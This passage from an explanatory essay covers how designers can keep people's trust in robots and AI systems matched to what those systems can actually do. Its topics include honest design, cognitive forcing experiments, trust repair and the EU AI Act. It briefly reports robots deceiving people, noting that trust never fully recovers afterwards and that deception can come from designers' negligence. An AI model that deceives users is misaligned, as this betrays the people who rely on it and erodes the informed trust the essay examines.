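Malle and colleagues give several reasons why telling people about a robot's limits often doesn't work. If the information is in a manual, people won't read it. Manufacturers may be reluctant to provide it because they have contracts to fulfil and funders to satisfy. Journalists and policymakers want to present new technology in a positive light.

Even people who receive the information may not act on it, because they infer abilities automatically from a robot's eyes, movement and speech. In one study that Malle and colleagues describe, people took the visual perspective of a very humanlike robot even after researchers told them it was a wax figure. Taking a robot's perspective is different from trusting it, and Malle and colleagues leave open whether explicit information can correct people's mistaken ideas about a machine.

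A system that tells a user about its limits can interrupt what she is doing or make her suspect that something has gone wrong. A robot that explains its weaknesses well may seem so sophisticated that she credits it with wisdom or concern for her.

These obstacles call for different responses. If users don't read the manual, a designer can move the warning from page 40 to the screen where they switch the feature on. Commercial pressure is harder for a designer to resist alone and may require regulation. Automatic inferences are the most serious obstacle with naive users, who may accept a warning as true and then behave as if they had never heard it.

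Better technical education might help users understand machines, but Malle and colleagues object that access to good education is very unequal, so relying on it would leave poorer people easier to mislead and exploit. They also expect people to keep making automatic inferences even after such education.

### Making failure a real possibility

Naive users may take failure more seriously once they have experienced it. In the German driving simulator, drivers who had practised a malfunction and heard what could cause it seemed less disturbed by a later one, although the groups were small. This practice suits experts whose trust has become naive, such as the control-room operator with her shutdown system. An unannounced drill in which the system fails could make her take failure more seriously than another lecture would. The drill should include the fault's real symptoms, or she may learn to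 expect the wrong kind of failure.

Rodriguez makes the more radical suggestion of building less reliable systems so that people keep using their own judgement. The results give this idea mixed support. Adding errors to a program that gave explanations reduced the estimated loss of learning by about a third in the film experiment, but increased it by about a third in the dining game. Errors without explanations reduced learning in both.

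Deliberate errors also mislead people who rely on the aid. If a designer lowered the lookout's aid from 95% to 90% accuracy in clear weather, a lookout who always followed it would make 50 more mistakes per 1,000 objects. A simulated failure could teach the same lesson without putting a ship at risk.

Seeing a system fail too often can lead people to distrust it, especially if it fails at tasks they find easy. Drills should therefore show the conditions in which the system works as well as those in which it fails.

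### Honest design

Designers can also prevent false expectations from forming. Malle and colleagues borrow the idea of honest design from the designer Dieter Rams, who held that design should not make a product seem "more innovative, powerful or valuable than it really is". A robot that can't hear shouldn't have ears or ask how anyone is. Since people infer abilities from appearance, honest design can help users who would never read a warning.

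Malle and colleagues contrast the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, with Pepper, a humanoid robot. The Roomba looks like a household appliance, and its owner can soon see how well it cleans. Its makers improved it in small steps, for example by replacing coded beeps with spoken error messages, so owners had little to relearn. Pepper had arms, hands and a head that seemed to follow people. Its marketing mentioned an "emotional engine", but Malle and colleagues write that it had no programmed model of emotion. They would have started with a less human shape and a gaze that worked, and added human features only as the robot gained matching abilities.

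A system's name also creates expectations. Some carmakers have chosen modest names such as "Traffic Jam Assist", while Tesla chose "Autopilot". Malle and colleagues cite a study in which people overestimated the abilities of Tesla's cars more than those of comparable brands. The name may have contributed, but so may the company's advertising and reputation.

Increasing automation in small steps doesn't always keep people's expectations in line with what the system can do. Malle and colleagues argue that as cars take over more of the driving, people at some point start acting like passengers, who read or take naps. A car that handles 99% of a journey may therefore be more dangerous than one that handles half of it, if it still needs the driver for the remaining 1%.

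Honest design may also make a machine less appealing. People in the lift experiment were more willing to use a robot they liked, and a plain box may be harder to like than a robot with a face. Fluent prose is much of what makes an AI model useful, so a designer can't simply remove it, but she can make answers the model has checked look different from its guesses.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

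Asking people to decide before they see a system's advice protects them without requiring them to believe a warning. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of cases.

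One design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these designs with ordinary displays that gave the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table shows how well people chose which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
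|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were forced to think answered correctly more than three times as often, but still much less often than people who had no AI. Over all questions, the forcing designs made no significant difference. The averages imply that in 100 questions, people with ordinary explanations were right on about 54 of the 75 where the AI was right and two of the 25 where it was wrong. People who were forced to think were right on about 50 and seven. The designs therefore seem to have led people to follow less bad advice but reject more good advice, which is worthwhile only if following bad advice does more harm.

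The benefit was also smaller for the whole decision, which included choosing a replacement. When the AI was wrong, people got 9% of these decisions right with forcing and 3% without, but they followed its wrong suggestion about equally often either way. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so their experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

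People found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust the AI less in the conditions where they best resisted its errors. The designs may also help some people more than others. Among people who enjoy hard thinking, the share of fully correct decisions when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that was not statistically significant, but both groups became much better at finding the ingredient to remove.

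Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice, particularly on people who don't enjoy hard thinking. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to their mental effort, though participants thought it was more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed. Combining both prompts may have been ineffective or even harmful.

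Neither result comes from a direct test of deciding first. Deciding first may also not be enough, because Jones and colleagues' students answered every question alone first, and many still gave up correct answers because of the AI.

Deciding first does let people notice how often they disagree with a machine, an advantage these studies don't measure. If the lookout's errors are unrelated to the aid's, she will disagree with it on 23% of objects in clear weather and 44% in fog. She could notice this change even if she never learned who was right. But at ten seconds an object, the prompt would add nearly three hours to classifying 1,000 objects. A lookout with naive trust might also conclude from every disagreement that he was wrong.

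### Blocking use outside tested conditions

Designers can disable a system in conditions where it performs badly, without relying on what users believe about it. If there is fog in 20% of cases, disabling the lookout's aid in fog would raise a naive lookout's accuracy from 88% to 92%, the same as an informed lookout's.

This assumes the aid always detects fog. If it misses half of the foggy cases and shuts down by mistake in 10% of clear ones, his accuracy is 88.8%, barely better than with no restriction. The Tesla crashes in poor visibility suggest that a camera can't always detect when its view is impaired, so a separate visibility sensor might work better.

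The timing of a restriction also matters. A car can safely refuse to start lane keeping in fog, but switching lane keeping off at 110 km/h when fog appears could be dangerous. Malle and colleagues point out that a person who has been acting as a passenger needs time to look around, understand the situation, make a plan and act. The car may therefore have to slow down or stop by itself.

Restrictions can also hinder informed users, who sometimes have good reason to use a system where it is weak, for instance because its errors are less serious than their own. The designer could allow such users to override the restriction, but naive users might override it too. A driver who is used to restrictions may also come to assume the car is safe whenever he can switch the feature on.

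### Keeping knowledge current

Users' trust can stop being informed through no mistake of their own when an AI model is updated. A new version can be better overall but worse at particular tasks, as with GPT-6.2 Sol. A useful update notice would list the tasks the new version does worse as well as those it does better.

Robert Hoffman and colleagues propose that designers let operators explore a system's limits. A sonar operator, for example, could run her mine-detection software on 20 images of mines on sand and 20 of mines among boulders, all with known answers. If the software detects 90% of mines on sand and 60% among boulders, she can expect it to find about 18 of the first set and 12 of the second. She would also see which mines it missed, which she can't see in ordinary work.

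After an update, she could run the same images again. If the software still found 90% of mines on sand, it would have only about one chance in 2,400 of finding 12 or fewer out of 20, so a result that low would strongly suggest that something had changed.

Such tests are less useful for rare failures. If software fails once in 1,000 images, the operator would need about 3,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. She can also only test the conditions she thinks of, and some tests are too dangerous to do in real use. To explore the limits of lane keeping by letting a car drift towards a barrier, drivers would need a simulator or a closed track. Probing therefore suits trained operators better than naive users, who see no reason to look for failures.

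### Repairing trust after a failure

People who distrust a system without good reason need to see it perform well in the conditions they doubt. This is difficult when they have stopped using it, so a designer could run the system in the background and show the operator its results later. The sonar operator who rejected her software after it missed some obvious mines could then see that it finds more mines than she does on murky images.

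The right way to repair trust after an error depends on the cause. *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* (Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) divides failures that damage trust in robots into four types. It classifies a robot's action by whether its designers meant it to act that way and whether, in hindsight, it should have.

| Failure | What happens | Suggested repairs |
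|---|---|---|
| Design | The robot does what its designers intended, but they made a poor choice | Better interaction design, explanation, apology |
| System | The robot doesn't do what its designers intended | A fix, an alternative way to finish the task, explanation, apology |
| Expectation | The robot acts correctly, but the user expected something else | Explanation, apology, better interaction design, training |
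| User | The user does something they shouldn't, by accident or on purpose | Training and better design for accidents; for deliberate misuse, asking for a reason, showing emotion or involving an authority figure |

Suppose someone sends a robot to the dining room and it starts turning on the spot. If its software has crashed, this is a system failure, and engineers need to fix it. If the robot is turning to work out where it is, this is an expectation failure, and the robot can explain that it must know its position before setting off. If it gives no explanation, a poor choice by its designers may have caused the confusion, which is a design failure. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend dealing with the original cause first, so the designers should add the explanation for future users as well as apologise to this one.

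Tolmeijer and colleagues rank failures by multiplying a score for how often each happens by a score for how much it harms trust. Their example is a robot that worked in a care home for just over a year in total. Software failures scored highest, at 3 × 3 = 9, and happened about once in every seven interactions. Unexpected actions came next, at 2 × 4 = 8. One person called the robot "stupid" because it would start talking to a wall. Only three of the seven frequency scores came from the robot's records, and the rest of the scores depended partly on the researchers' judgement, so the ranking may not apply to other robots.

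Research suggests that the timing of apologies and promises matters. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a study of a simulated emergency in which an apology right after a robot's mistake didn't restore trust, but one just before the person's next decision did. Promises worked better than apologies. Trust also recovered after a series of reliable actions, but never fully if the robot had also deceived people.

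An apology doesn't make a robot more trustworthy. If a robot has led someone the wrong way and nobody has fixed the fault, an apology just before the next turning could persuade them to follow it into danger. Designers should therefore try to restore trust only to the level that the robot now deserves. A user who trusted the robot naively may have learned from the mistake that it can fail, and a reassuring apology could undo that lesson. It would be better to tell the user what went wrong, whether anyone has fixed it, and when it might happen again.

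### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act deals with users' knowledge. It covers organisations that provide AI systems and those that use them in their work. According to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), the article began to apply on 2 February 2025. It originally required these organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, they only have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they don't have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level.

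*AI literacy*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the Act's definition of AI literacy, which includes the knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and awareness of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. Informed trust requires something close to this, but a doctor can't learn from general knowledge of AI where a particular diagnostic program fails. The European Commission's *EU Commission AI literacy questions and answers*, guidance from before the amendment, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". That fits Malle and colleagues' point about unread manuals.

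Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It applies to high-risk systems, which include some used in employment, education and migration. Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their capabilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

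Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The control-room operator could define the term and still believe that her own system won't fail. The ability to override or stop a system won't help her either unless she sees a reason to use it, so it is more useful to someone with informed trust, who knows when to intervene. Article 4 also concerns staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, so it does little for a parent who buys a robot for her child.

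### Whether informing users shifts the blame

One objection to requiring informed users is that a company can warn them about a problem it could have fixed, then blame them when the system fails. A carmaker could warn on page 200 of the manual that lane keeping may fail in fog, leave the feature available in fog, and call every crash in fog misuse.

A warning can cost more than a fix, even when most people follow it. Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars and could disable lane keeping in fog for $20 a car, or $2 million. It prints a warning instead, and 90% of drivers follow it. If each of the other 10,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash that costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5 million from ten crashes. The warning saves the carmaker money only if others pay more than $3 million of that.

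Withholding the information would not protect anyone, though. A driver who doesn't know about the fog problem is in more danger than one who does, whoever pays for the damage. So what users should know and who should be liable are separate questions. Aroyo and colleagues call for both education that helps people recognise when they trust a machine too much and liability rules that divide the risk appropriately among the parties involved. They also argue that designers must take account of people's tendency to see machines as human, and that a robot can deceive people through its designers' negligence as well as on purpose. On that view, a company that gives its robot a caring voice could not excuse itself by stating in the manual that the robot has no feelings.

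A warning gives a company a better defence if users could have acted on it. "This model can make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it doesn't help anyone decide which ones to check. A lookout can use the warning "This aid is right 60% of the time in fog" to decide when to stop following the aid, if she sees the warning in time and is allowed to ignore the aid. If her employer disciplines lookouts who overrule the aid, the employer bears much of the responsibility for the resulting errors, however well informed she is.

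If companies were liable for every failure, a manufacturer might disable a useful feature in any condition where someone could misuse it, even for trained operators who know its limits. It is fairer to expect more of a sonar operator who has test results, practice and time to check than of a patient who first encounters a surgical robot on the morning of her operation.
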